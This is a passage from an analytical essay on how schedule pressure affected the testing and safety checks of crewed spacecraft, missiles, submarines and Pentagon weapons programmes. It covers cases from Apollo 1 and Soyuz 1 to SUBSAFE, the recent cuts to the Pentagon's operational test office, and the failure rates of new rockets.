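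The board concluded that the procedures were issued too late for the team to learn them, but that this did not contribute to the accident. It attributed the wider disorder to problems in management and in relations between NASA's centres and the contractor. Haste may well have made those problems worse, particularly the poor wiring, but the board did not say so.

Haste is a weaker explanation for the pure oxygen in the Apollo 1 cabin. NASA had used it in all 16 of its earlier crewed flights without a cabin fire, which probably made it seem safer than it was. But that was too few flights to prove it safe, and the earlier capsules were smaller and simpler. After the accident, investigators closely reproduced the fire in a full-scale model of the cabin. NASA could have run this test before putting anyone inside, and it would not have taken long.

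### Three failed rehearsals for Soyuz 1

The Soviet plan for Soyuz went far beyond a first test flight. Vladimir Komarov would go up alone in Soyuz 1, and three more cosmonauts would follow the next day in Soyuz 2. The ships would dock, which no two Soviet spacecraft had done before, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would climb across to join Komarov.

Vasily Mishin's design bureau had attempted three uncrewed Soyuz flights. The table is based on Asif Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet space programme.

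| Date | What went wrong | What it meant for a crew |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November 1966 | The ship lost almost all the propellant for one set of thrusters within 15 minutes. It later came down off course and blew itself up | Many officials thought a cosmonaut could have landed it |
| 14 December 1966 | The launch stopped at ignition. The escape rocket fired 27 minutes later, setting off an explosion that destroyed the pad and killed one person | The capsule landed safely |
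| 7 February 1967 | A sensor failed and the main steering thrusters ran out of propellant. The capsule landed on the frozen Aral Sea and sank, with a hole in its base | The loss of air would have killed the crew |

After both flights that reached orbit, officials argued that a cosmonaut could have corrected the steering problems by hand. They had a point, because Komarov later steered Soyuz 1 out of orbit by hand after its automatic system failed, but a cosmonaut could not have repaired a hole in the heat shield.

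In February and March, Mishin's deputies asked the engineers responsible for each system whether Soyuz was ready for a crew. Most said yes, but Ivan Prudnikov, a department head, objected that the strengthened heat shield needed more testing. In The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, Siddiqi names two other officials who objected at various stages, but the majority outvoted all three.

On 25 March Nikolai Kamanin, who ran cosmonaut training, assured the government's military-industrial commission that he had full confidence in the flight. On 14 April engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two ships, including faults in their communications and steering systems. The next day Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident but lacked strong enough grounds to object.

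Soyuz 1 lifted off on 23 April. One of its two solar panels failed to open, leaving it short of power, and a sensor it needed for steering did not work. Officials cancelled Soyuz 2 and told Komarov to return. After two failed attempts, he lined up the ship by hand and fired its engine correctly.

### The parachute

A small braking parachute should then have pulled the main parachute out of its container. According to the official investigation, the container jammed in the following way:

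1. At an altitude of about 9.5 kilometres, the container's lid came off and the pressure inside the container fell to that of the thin air outside.
2. The cabin around the container was still at sea-level pressure. The difference was about 0.7 of an atmosphere, or seven tonnes on every square metre of the container's walls.
3. The walls bent inwards and gripped the tightly packed parachute, and the braking parachute could not pull it free.
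4. The reserve parachute came out but tangled with the braking parachute, which was still attached.

The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometres per hour, killing Komarov.

None of the uncrewed flights could have revealed this fault. The first capsule blew up before it needed a parachute, and the second never reached space. The third came down from orbit, but the hole in its base let out the cabin air, so no pressure difference squeezed the container.

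The parachute had worked in at least four drop tests, too few to show that it was reliable, but even the three objectors had not worried about it.

Engineers also circulated an unofficial explanation, which Boris Chertok later published. In this version, factory workers had baked the capsule's heat-resistant coating without first fitting the parachute containers, and resin left the inside of the containers rough and sticky. Some of the workers denied it. Mishin believed for years that someone had packed the parachute badly.

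If either the pressure or the resin caused the crash, Soyuz 2 had the same fault, and its crew would probably have died too. Another uncrewed flight with an undamaged capsule would therefore have had a good chance of revealing the fault. The gaps between the earlier attempts were 16 and 55 days, so another flight might have taken a month or two. After the crash, the Soviet Union launched no cosmonauts for 18 months.

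### How much pressure came from the Kremlin

The Soviet Union had flown no cosmonauts for two years, while the United States had flown ten crews in its Gemini spacecraft. May Day and a meeting of communist leaders in Czechoslovakia were approaching, and 1967 was the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. Siddiqi concludes that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the space programme, put great pressure on the engineers to fly.

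The fear of delay had already affected the design. In 1966 engineers found that the hatch was too narrow for a cosmonaut wearing a backpack. Mishin refused to widen it on the first few ships because that would have postponed the launches by months, so the cosmonauts had to wear the pack at the waist.

Mishin complained in 1990 that officials had always hurried him, but he denied that the deadlines had caused mistakes. He said none of his system managers would have approved the flight without being sure of their equipment. He had approved the flight himself, so his denial is not very strong evidence.

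Komarov may have wanted to fly as much as the politicians wanted him to. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soyuz-1 flight planning* cites notes by Mishin in which Komarov presses for an early move to crewed flights. Chertok heard similar impatience from Yuri Gagarin, the first man in space and Komarov's backup. But Komarov made his request on 17 January, before the flight that ended with a hole in the capsule. In another account, which RussianSpaceWeb describes as difficult to corroborate, Ustinov threatened to strip Komarov of his medals and rank if he refused to fly.

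There is good evidence of pressure to launch, but no reliable evidence of a direct order to launch over the engineers' objections. The engineers mostly agreed to the launch. One engineer who later emigrated to the United States claimed that the Communist Party had ordered it, but his account also gets the number of preliminary launches wrong, giving four instead of three.

### The story of the 203 faults

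Popular accounts often say that inspectors found 203 faults in Soyuz 1 before launch. IFLScience's *The Man Who Fell From Space* traces the number to *Starman*, a 1998 biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony. According to the book, Gagarin and senior technicians found the faults and listed them in a ten-page memo, which nobody dared give to Brezhnev.

The story of the memo comes from Venyamin Russayev, a former KGB officer who said he had been Gagarin's friend. He also said that Komarov expected to die but would not withdraw, because Gagarin would have had to take his place. Robert Pearlman, a space historian, told Live Science that nobody had heard of Russayev before or verified his account (*New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*).

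Siddiqi has rejected several other claims in the book, but Gizmodo's *What really happened to cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* notes that his rebuttal did not address the memo. The memo may have existed, but until somebody finds it, the best documented figure is at least 101 anomalies across both ships, reported on 14 April.

The book also describes Gagarin demanding a spacesuit on the morning of the launch. Bizony wrote in SpaceNews that he heard this from the journalist Yaroslav Golovanov in 1997. Siddiqi says Golovanov never wrote this, though he could still have said it. Soyuz crews did not wear spacesuits at the time, so if Gagarin did ask for one, it is hard to know what he meant.

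The story that Komarov screamed and cursed his superiors as he fell has much weaker support. It comes from Perry Fellwock, who said he had worked for American signals intelligence. The Americans probably were listening, since a declassified CIA note cites Komarov's transmissions as evidence that his ship had three seats. But the antenna he would have needed to transmit during the fall was in the lines of the main parachute, which never opened. In the surviving recordings he is calm, and his last words report that the ship's modules have separated. Bizony stands by Russayev's account but now wishes he had given Fellwock's less weight.

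### Apollo 8

NASA also changed its plans in a hurry in 1968. It had intended to test the lunar lander in Earth orbit on Apollo 8 and send a crew to the Moon on a later flight, but the lander was months late. In August George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending Apollo 8 to orbit the Moon in December without a lander.

Fear of the Soviet Union was part of the reason. Bizony writes that NASA's leaders had good grounds to think the Soviet Union might send a crew around the Moon first. In September the uncrewed Soviet ship Zond 5, a stripped-down Soyuz, flew around the Moon and returned to Earth. Low had made his proposal a month earlier, so Zond 5 cannot have given him the idea, but it made waiting less attractive. The lander's delay was at least as important, because waiting for it would have left a finished rocket and spacecraft idle for months.

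Apollo 8 carried serious risks. The Saturn V had flown only twice, and on the second flight it had shaken violently and some of its engines had failed. The spacecraft also depended on a single main engine to leave lunar orbit, because it carried no lander whose engine could have served as a backup.

NASA did not commit itself to the Moon in August, however. The plan still had to pass several tests and reviews:

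- Engineers had to show in ground tests that they had fixed the Saturn V's faults.
- Apollo 7 had to succeed in October. It was the first crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, and it lasted 11 days. Its crew fired the main engine eight times, and it worked every time.
- In November the heads of the main contractors and NASA's senior managers reviewed the results. Thomas Paine, NASA's acting head, then approved the flight to lunar orbit.
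- In December the launch team had to complete a flight-readiness review and a full rehearsal of the countdown.

Controllers could also cut the mission short at several points after launch. They checked the spacecraft in Earth orbit before sending it to the Moon, and the crew briefly fired the main engine on the way. If controllers had decided against entering lunar orbit, the planned path would have carried the spacecraft around the Moon and back to Earth.

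Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968 and orbited the Moon ten times, but its success does not show that the risk was small. Eight successful engine firings on Apollo 7 could not by themselves rule out a 30% failure rate per firing, although engineers had also fired engines of that type on uncrewed flights and many times on the ground.

### Test flights, objections and dates

| | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 | Apollo 8 |
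|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier flights | Two uncrewed capsules recovered in 1966 | Three uncrewed attempts, none fully successful | Several uncrewed flights, then Apollo 7 |
| Power to stop | Managers could stop the test but did not see the danger | A majority overruled the objectors | Managers could choose a safer mission until November, and controllers could turn back later |
| Room to move the date | The launch had already slipped | May Day and the summit were fixed | The Moon was in a suitable position again each month |

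Successful uncrewed flights were necessary for a crew's safety but did not guarantee it. Apollo 4 had shown in 1967 that the heat shield could withstand reentry at close to the speed of a return from the Moon, while Soviet engineers had never recovered an undamaged Soyuz from orbit. But the two uncrewed flights before Apollo 1 did not reveal the danger of fire in a cabin full of oxygen, wiring and flammable materials.

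The power to stop a launch helps only if someone knows of a reason to use it. During the Apollo 1 test, controllers had paused the countdown because of bad communications, so they were willing to stop for a problem they knew about. Prudnikov might have delayed Soyuz 1 if his objection had counted for more than one vote, but the delay would have saved Komarov only if Mishin had used it for another uncrewed flight.

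A movable date made it much easier to act on bad news. If Apollo 7 had gone badly, NASA could have kept Apollo 8 in Earth orbit or postponed it, and would still have had a year left to meet Kennedy's deadline. NASA had also become more careful since the fire, which forced it to stop flying crews for 20 months. Apollo 8 benefited from that delay, during which NASA installed a hatch that opened outwards and replaced much of the flammable material.

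### Artemis and the Chinese landing

The United States and China are now both trying to land astronauts on the Moon. China's stated goal is to do so before 2030. NASA's Artemis programme aims for the end of 2028, so it could slip by about a year and still meet China's deadline.

China tested important parts of its system on the ground in 2025. It practised landing and taking off with a lander suspended from a tower, and it fired all seven engines of a Long March 10 first stage together. The rocket for the Moon flight will join three such stages, with 21 engines in total, so this did not test the whole cluster, but it was still much more than the engineers of the Soviet N1 did.

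NASA has had to decide whether to fly a crew behind a heat shield design that had performed poorly. The shield on Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, lost chunks of charred material during its return. Engineers concluded that pressure had built up inside the less permeable parts of the shield and cracked them. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports that the capsule's "skip" entry, in which it dipped into the atmosphere, rose and then descended again, contributed to the damage.

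NASA kept the same heat shield design for Artemis II, which carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, but chose a slightly steeper return path. NASA (2026) says further analysis confirms that the shield performed as expected. The agency counted nine places where charred material had come off, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026). NASA still plans to change the design for later capsules.

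NASA's decision to fly a crew on Artemis II looks a little like the one before Soyuz 1, because NASA had not first tested the new return path without a crew. But the Artemis I capsule had come home intact despite the damage to its heat shield, and NASA postponed Artemis II by more than a year, partly to find the cause. Artemis II's result supports the engineers' explanation of the damage, though one good flight is not much evidence about how often the shield would fail.

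In February 2026 NASA added a test before the Moon landing. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit instead of going to the Moon, and its crew will practise docking with landers built by SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA will not choose between the landers until tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

The extra test leaves less time for everything else. In September, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told employees that Artemis III was about three months late and that summer 2027 was the "best-case scenario" (Sauers, *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, 2026). A launch then would preserve two chances to land in 2028. In October, officials said the mission was on track for mid-2027 and that they planned a trial fuelling of the rocket around the end of this year (Aerospace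 America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). They have not announced a firm launch date.

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, doubts the plan for the first landing, Artemis IV. *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026) reports that the panel said in October it would formally recommend that Isaacman re-examine the mission. SatNews' *NASA Safety Panel Urges Architecture Review Over Lunar Lander Refueling Demands* (2026) links this advice to the need to refuel the lander.

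Refuelling in space adds many steps that all have to work. If a landing needed ten tanker flights and each had a 95% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). NASA could replace a failed tanker, but the mission would have to wait while the very cold propellant already in orbit slowly boiled away. The panel can only advise, so Isaacman, who is trying to meet the 2028 date, will have to decide whether to change the mission.

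## Which tests and acceptance rules survived

Hurried programmes kept some checks, dropped or weakened others, and added new ones after failures. The officer who blew up the first Atlas in 1957 did not need permission from anyone in the missile programme. NASA's safety panel, by contrast, can advise the agency to rethink a Moon landing but cannot stop one.

| Practice | Kept | Cut or weakened | Added after a failure |
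|---|---|---|---|
| Running the complete machine on the ground | Saturn V stages; Titan in its silo | N1 first stage | – |
| Testing with ordinary crews before service | – | Atlas; American missile interceptors | Atlas, in the Golden Ram programme |
| A sound flight without a crew first | Apollo 7 and 8 spacecraft | Soyuz 1; Saturn V, which carried a crew straight after a faulty flight | – |
| Sampling from production or stock | N1 engines; W47 warheads | American interceptors, which the programme repaired instead of using up in tests | – |
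| Checking an alarm against other sensors | NORAD, 1979 and 1980; Oko, 1983 | Thule, which opened without its tracking radars | SAC's instructions to duty officers, 1980 |
| Reviewing readiness | Apollo 8 | Apollo 1; N1; Soyuz 1 | – |
| Protecting people near a launch | Atlas, 1957; N1, 1969 | R-16, 1960 | – |
| Guarding against an accidental nuclear explosion | B28 bomb, grounded in 1959 | Violet Club | One-point safety as a numerical rule, 1968 |

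Almost every programme kept some precautions. For example, the engineers who launched the N1 without test-firing its first stage on the ground still cleared the area around the pad.

### Range safety

A range safety officer watches a launch and destroys the rocket if it threatens people on the ground. Americans learned early that their ranges needed one, when a modified V-2 launched from White Sands, New Mexico, in May 1947 flew the wrong way and came down near Ciudad Juárez, Mexico.

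The procedure works roughly like this:

1. Before the launch, analysts work out where the wreckage would fall if the rocket failed at each moment of its flight. They draw limits on a map to protect towns and shipping.
2. During the flight, radars track the rocket, and a display shows where it would land if its engines stopped at once.
3. If that point crosses a limit, the officer sends a coded radio command.
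4. Receivers on the rocket set off charges that split the tanks, so that the propellant burns in the air and not on a town.

Geography also helped. *Assured Access* (Spires, 2021) describes how rockets from Cape Canaveral flew south-east, away from large towns and important shipping lanes, and over islands with tracking stations.

The safety officer works for the range and has no launch date of his own to meet. In April 1957, an officer at the Cape destroyed a Thor missile that was flying correctly. Someone had wired his display backwards, and it showed the missile heading inland. The Air Force badly wanted the Thor, but it kept the rule that let safety officers destroy missiles in flight. Crewed rockets also carry destruct charges. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control until the safety officer destroyed them.

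Soviet ranges were in thinly populated areas, and Soviet rockets generally shut down their own engines when something went wrong. This protected people far away but not the launch pad, as an N1 failure showed in 1969.

### Launching weapons taken from service

Tests prepared by experts gave Strategic Air Command (SAC) little idea of how its missiles would perform in a war. Anderson told manufacturers in 1960 that SAC had to launch some missiles of each type every year, in conditions as close as possible to real service. He wanted some of the tests held without notice, to put crews and equipment under wartime pressure.

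The Air Force later made test launches of deployed missiles routine for the Minuteman. It picks a missile at random from the silos so that a base can't send its best one. It then takes the missile to Vandenberg in California, replaces the warhead with instruments, and has a crew from the missile's own base launch it.

Regular launches can pay for themselves because planners who know a missile's reliability more precisely can need fewer missiles. Anderson imagined a missile that had succeeded in 8 of 20 firings (40%), and a commander who wanted a 95% chance of destroying each target. Those results would give 90% confidence that the true reliability was at least 25%, so a cautious planner would need ten missiles per target. If the planner knew that the reliability was exactly 40%, six would be enough (1 − 0.6⁶ = 95%).

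Launches also find faults that develop with age, if the faults are common. If a fifth of the missiles have a serious defect, four random launches have a 59% chance of including at least one, and twelve have a 93% chance. But if only one in a hundred has it, the Air Force would need about 17 years of launches, at four a year, for an even chance of finding it.

A test launch from Vandenberg doesn't test the missile's operational silo. In 1965 the Air Force successfully launched a Minuteman from its own silo in South Dakota, with only enough fuel for seven seconds. Attempts in North Dakota the following year failed. In 1974 Congress blocked a plan to fire missiles at full range from Montana, over several western states. Those launches would have been the most realistic test, but they would have endangered people under the flight path, so the Air Force has had to rely on less realistic ones.

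### Confirmation by a second kind of sensor

A warning satellite detects the heat of a rocket's exhaust, while a radar picks up echoes from the missile itself. Sunlight can trigger a false alarm from the satellite, as the moon can from the radar, but both are unlikely to happen in the same few minutes. If each system gave one ten-minute false alarm a month, at a random time, the two alarms would overlap about once in 180 years.

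Checking one sensor against another works only if the two don't share a weakness. In June 1980, for example, one faulty chip put false missiles on the screens of several command posts, so agreement between two posts would not have confirmed an attack.

In 1960 there were no satellites to check Thule's warnings against. From 1961 SAC kept a B-52 bomber in the air nearby so that, if contact with the base was lost, the crew could see whether it had been attacked or a telephone line had broken. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near Thule with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The high explosive in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

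Waiting for a second sensor could also use up half the time for a decision. The National Security Archive puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes from satellites and about 15 from radars. For missiles from submarines close to the coast, the radars gave only three to seven minutes. The practice of waiting has lasted partly because it does not delay the fielding of any system, but leaders who want to fire before enemy missiles land have a reason to shorten the wait. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, argued that this happened in the late 1970s, when American war plans added an option to launch during an attack. He thought this option weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was under way.

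The Soviet Union's Perimeter system of the 1980s also needed more than one kind of evidence before it could launch missiles semi-automatically. The conditions included lost contact with the country's leaders and nuclear detonations.

### Signatures before a launch

At a readiness review, the people responsible for each part of a system report that part's remaining faults and unfinished tests, then sign a statement that it is ready. Signing is meant to make them check carefully, since each will have to answer for what they signed.

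Before the Apollo 1 fire, managers went ahead on an oral agreement, though no one had signed the list of unfinished jobs. But a signature gives little protection on its own, as the loss of Challenger showed. On the evening before its last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. After NASA officials objected, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and a vice-president signed a recommendation to launch. The seals in one booster failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

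The engineers later complained that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe. Nikolai Kamanin similarly had doubts before Soyuz 1 but thought his grounds for objecting were too weak. If doubters have to supply the proof, a shortage of tests helps the case for launching, because there are fewer results that could show a problem. Apollo 8 had a better review because Apollo 7 had to fly successfully first.

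According to Spires, officials were much stricter after the loss of Challenger and two Titan rockets. They stopped flights of the shuttle and the military's other large rockets until engineers had dealt with the problems, and the shuttle did not fly again for 31 months.

### Soviet inspectors and state commissions

The Soviet Union had two formal checks on new weapons. The defence ministry stationed its own officers in the factories, where they checked products against the specifications and could reject them. A state commission of generals, officials and chief designers then supervised the flight tests, approved each launch and recommended whether the armed forces should accept the weapon.

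The inspectors did not work for the factory manager, but they could enforce only the tests in the agreed procedure. The rules for the N1's engines let most of them fly without a test firing, and the officer at Kuznetsov's factory followed those rules.

The commissions had plenty of power, but their members wanted to meet the deadline. Marshal Nedelin, who chaired the R-16's commission, was in a hurry to fly the missile. The N1's commission relied on assurances from the designers whose equipment it was judging.

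The Soviet system was sometimes slower than the American one to accept weapons. The first Soviet intercontinental missile entered service in January 1960, 32 months after its first flight in May 1957. The American Atlas was accepted 27 months after its first flight.

### SUBSAFE

After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank, the US Navy began requiring proof that a submarine was safe, instead of proof that it was dangerous. *Thresher*, the first of a new class, was lost on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive in the Atlantic with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably burst, spraying seawater onto electrical equipment and causing the reactor to shut down. The crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the pipes. Some later analysts think an electrical failure came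 first.

*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a congressional committee in 2003 that inspectors had tested 145 of them with ultrasound during the submarine's last shipyard visit, on the understanding that the work would not delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of all the joints would have been substandard. Despite this good evidence of a widespread fault, the Navy did not hold the ship back to test the rest.

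In December 1963 the US Navy started a programme called SUBSAFE. Its rules cover only the parts that keep water out and those a crew needs to recover from flooding. For each part, the shipyard must have a measurement, test record or other fact that somebody else can check. If this evidence is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, however good the part looks.

In the Navy, engineers who are not responsible for the schedule decide which technical solutions are acceptable, and the programme manager can choose only among those. A separate group of inspectors audits the work.

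By Sullivan's count, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has since lost only *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men, and it has never lost a submarine with a SUBSAFE certificate. *Scorpion* had no certificate because the Navy had postponed some of the work to get her back to sea sooner. Nobody knows why she sank, so the missing work may have had nothing to do with it.

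The comparison with 1915 overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because many of the early boats were primitive. Between the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, the Navy lost three submarines in about 18 years. One had a battery explosion, one collided with a ship, and the third was *Thresher*. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. SUBSAFE does not cover collisions or batteries, and submarines have improved in other ways, but the program probably accounts for a good share of the drop in losses.

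The system still depends on honest records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state admitted falsifying strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls. She had done so for about thirty years before anyone caught her.

### A test centre apart from the live warning system

NORAD had no separate place to test its software in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on the live warning screens. A test centre opened the following year, with computers for programmers to use away from the command post. They could run a simulated attack there without sending it to SAC or the Pentagon, and move a program to the live system only after it had worked there.

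A separate copy of the equipment would also have let engineers look for the fault of June 1980 without setting off a second alarm.

Testing a copy of a system cannot reveal every fault, because some faults occur only in one particular piece of equipment. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Blair found that warning systems continued to malfunction after 1980, but without setting off alerts. That is roughly what one would hope for from better testing and better checks on alarms, but it doesn't show which helped more.

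The centre also made testing easier to keep up. Programmers no longer had to take time on computers that were watching for an attack.

### The Pentagon's test office

In 1972 Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report operational test results before committing major weapons to production. GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, testimony from June 1983, found that the reports omitted test results and known weaknesses. GAO was also concerned that officials were giving test results too little weight because of the threat from abroad and the programmes' national priority.

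The people buying the weapons also oversaw the tests. According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created the independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because of reports of this conflict of interest. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which also mentions the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

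The U.S. Code requires the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to report to Congress before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production. The report gives the director's opinion on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive the same report as the Secretary of Defense. The director must also approve the test plan in writing before testing begins, and the contractor's employees may not take part in the test except in jobs they would also do in combat. But the director cannot veto production, so once Congress has the report, the Pentagon may go ahead with a weapon that failed its tests.

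GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the office's oversight of six weapons and found that it had had little effect on major production decisions. In 1997 GAO looked at 13 programmes and found that the office had made the tests more thorough and realistic. For example, the director insisted that the Army test its new Apache helicopter alongside the old one. In the tests, the old model attacked its own side 34 times and the new model never did. Extra tests also confirmed that the C-17 transport aircraft had limitations when dropping large numbers of paratroopers in close formation, and the Army had still not approved such drops in 1997.

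Service officials often thought the extra tests wasted time and money. In 1994 the Pentagon asked Congress to reduce the director's authority, and Congress refused.

### Ways round the law

Programmes could obey the law and still buy many untested weapons by continuing low-rate production for years. The Pentagon planned to build 810 AMRAAM air-to-air missiles during two years of low-rate production. According to GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (1994), it built more than 4,100 over six years. In 1989 Congress had defined low-rate production as the minimum needed for testing and for starting up the factory, but set no number. It also exempted ships and satellites, which are built slowly and in small numbers.

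GAO argued that starting low-rate production often settled whether a programme would go ahead, because officials rarely stopped one after that. The Navy's T-45A training aircraft later needed a new engine and new wings. A later law set a guideline of 10% of the planned total for low-rate production, but GAO's *Tactical Aircraft* reports that the Air Force planned to buy 80 F-22 fighters, or 18%, before finishing operational tests. The Pentagon replied that fixed limits could halt production lines while testing finished, which would also be expensive.

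Missile defence avoided the rule differently, because the Pentagon fielded its interceptors without deciding on full-rate production. Congress has since closed part of this gap, though it still allows early use. In 2006 it began requiring a report after a decision to use a major system early, and in 2008 it gave the director access to all the Missile Defense Agency's test records. In 2017 it extended the limit on production to parts of the missile defence system.

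The newest way round the tests may be the "middle tier", a faster route for buying weapons that skips many of the usual steps. By February 2026 the test office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier projects, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests. The law lets the director designate extra programmes for oversight, but the office needs enough staff to oversee them.

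### The cuts since 2025

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) explains that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

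The office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). After cuts, it had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts do not account for the whole drop. Even with the shorter list, the office went from about two programmes per authorised post to nearly four.

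The remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times reported that the office closed its directorate for space and missile defence, though it later built up a new space unit. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result, but such a finding would have been surprising only a year after the cuts.

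The wider policy also favours speed. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because troops can die waiting for a weapon. But operational tests are the best way to find out whether a new weapon reduces the danger to them, and his cuts left fewer people to oversee those tests.

A month later GAO made 13 recommendations for better testing, including bringing testers in earlier. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, but according to Senator Warren's office it had not carried out any of them by August 2026. Congress has defended the test office by legally requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for it. Appropriators also praised the office's value in preventing "catastrophic failure", in a statement that Bloomberg reporter Capaccio describes as not legally binding. They asked for a report on the effects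 of the cuts within 60 days, but the office had not delivered it by May.

By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed all its public annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. The U.S. Code requires an annual report and, if that report is restricted, an unrestricted version for Congress, but it does not explicitly require the Pentagon to put either on a website. The removal may therefore have been legal, but outsiders have lost an important source of information about which weapons work.

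### Why some checks survived

Managers may have kept some checks because they were quick, but that doesn't explain all their choices. Range safety and the random Minuteman launches hardly delay anyone. But NASA also kept years of engine and stage firings for the Saturn V, and the makers of the N1's generators tested them thoroughly despite officials' complaints. Managers also skipped some quick checks. NASA could have set fire to a model of the Apollo 1 cabin before the accident, and GMD's contractors could have checked the arms in the interceptor silos.

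Legal backing explains less than one might expect about which rules held up. The law on operational tests has lasted more than forty years, but programmes have repeatedly avoided its requirements, and staff cuts have weakened the testing office without changing its legal duties. SUBSAFE, which began as the Navy's own rule rather than a law, has an excellent record.

Independence from the schedule looks more promising as an explanation of which tests survived. It fits the range safety officer and SUBSAFE's engineers, but not the Saturn V or Atlas. The managers responsible for the Saturn V's ground tests also had to reach the Moon by 1970, and Schriever, who was in charge of the Atlas schedule, demanded five successful launches in a row. Independence was not always enough, either. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's test director, could only write a report, unlike the range safety officer, who can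 destroy a rocket himself. Coyle's advice did not stop the deployment of missile defences.

Managers sometimes accepted a danger they knew about because they were more afraid of missing the date. Nedelin sat beside a leaking, fully fuelled missile, and Britain issued Violet Club knowing that a road accident might set off a chain reaction. Danger to people nearby did make some managers careful. The Air Force grounded the B28 when it learned that the bomb might explode by accident.

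The explanation that best fits the cases is that tests survive when someone independent has the power to stop work, though that person may still give way, as General Kurushin did before the first N1 launch. A recent failure also helps. THAAD's managers slowed down after six missed intercepts, NASA became more careful after the Apollo fire, and the Navy created SUBSAFE within nine months of losing *Thresher*. The effect can wear off quickly, as it did in the GMD program, which within a few years of its failed launches was again delivering equipment it had not tested against a target.

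## How much of the damage came from haste

A hurried system that failed might have failed anyway. The Soviet N1 Moon rocket crashed on its first flight, but almost half of all new rockets fail the first time, including many that nobody hurried. Blaming haste requires evidence that the same engineers, with the same money, would probably have succeeded given more time.

Nobody can rerun a programme at a slower pace to measure how much damage haste caused. The next best evidence comes from comparing hurried programmes with slower ones, and from identifying decisions in a failed programme that its managers would have made differently without a deadline.

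### How often new rockets fail

Rockets are the easiest systems to compare because there have been thousands of launches and most failures are obvious. Seradata, which keeps a database of launches, counts early failures of new rockets since 2010 in *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025) and since 1990 in *Analysis and Data* (2013). The Space Review's *First flight facts* covers 1980 to March 2002. The FAA, which licenses American commercial launches, separates newcomers from experienced developers over almost the same years in its *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The last two percentages for second flights come from The Space Review.

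| New rockets | First flights that failed | Second flights that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2025 | 18 of 40 (45%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| 1990–2013 | 11 of 22 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| 1980–2002 | 14 of 29 (48%) | – |
| 1980–2002, newcomers | 8 of 11 (73%) | 57% |
| 1980–2002, experienced developers | 5 of 18 (28%) | 38% |

The last two rows add up to 13 first-flight failures, not 14, probably because the FAA counts only failures that could have endangered people on the ground. A satellite left in a poor orbit can count as a failure for The Space Review but not for the FAA.

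About 6% of all launches in The Space Review's count failed, and a new rocket was eight times as likely to fail as an average one. Launches continued to fail after the Moon race ended. *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* (Todd, Feast and colleagues, 2024) puts the failure rate for all orbital launches at more than 5% and finds no significant improvement in fifty years.

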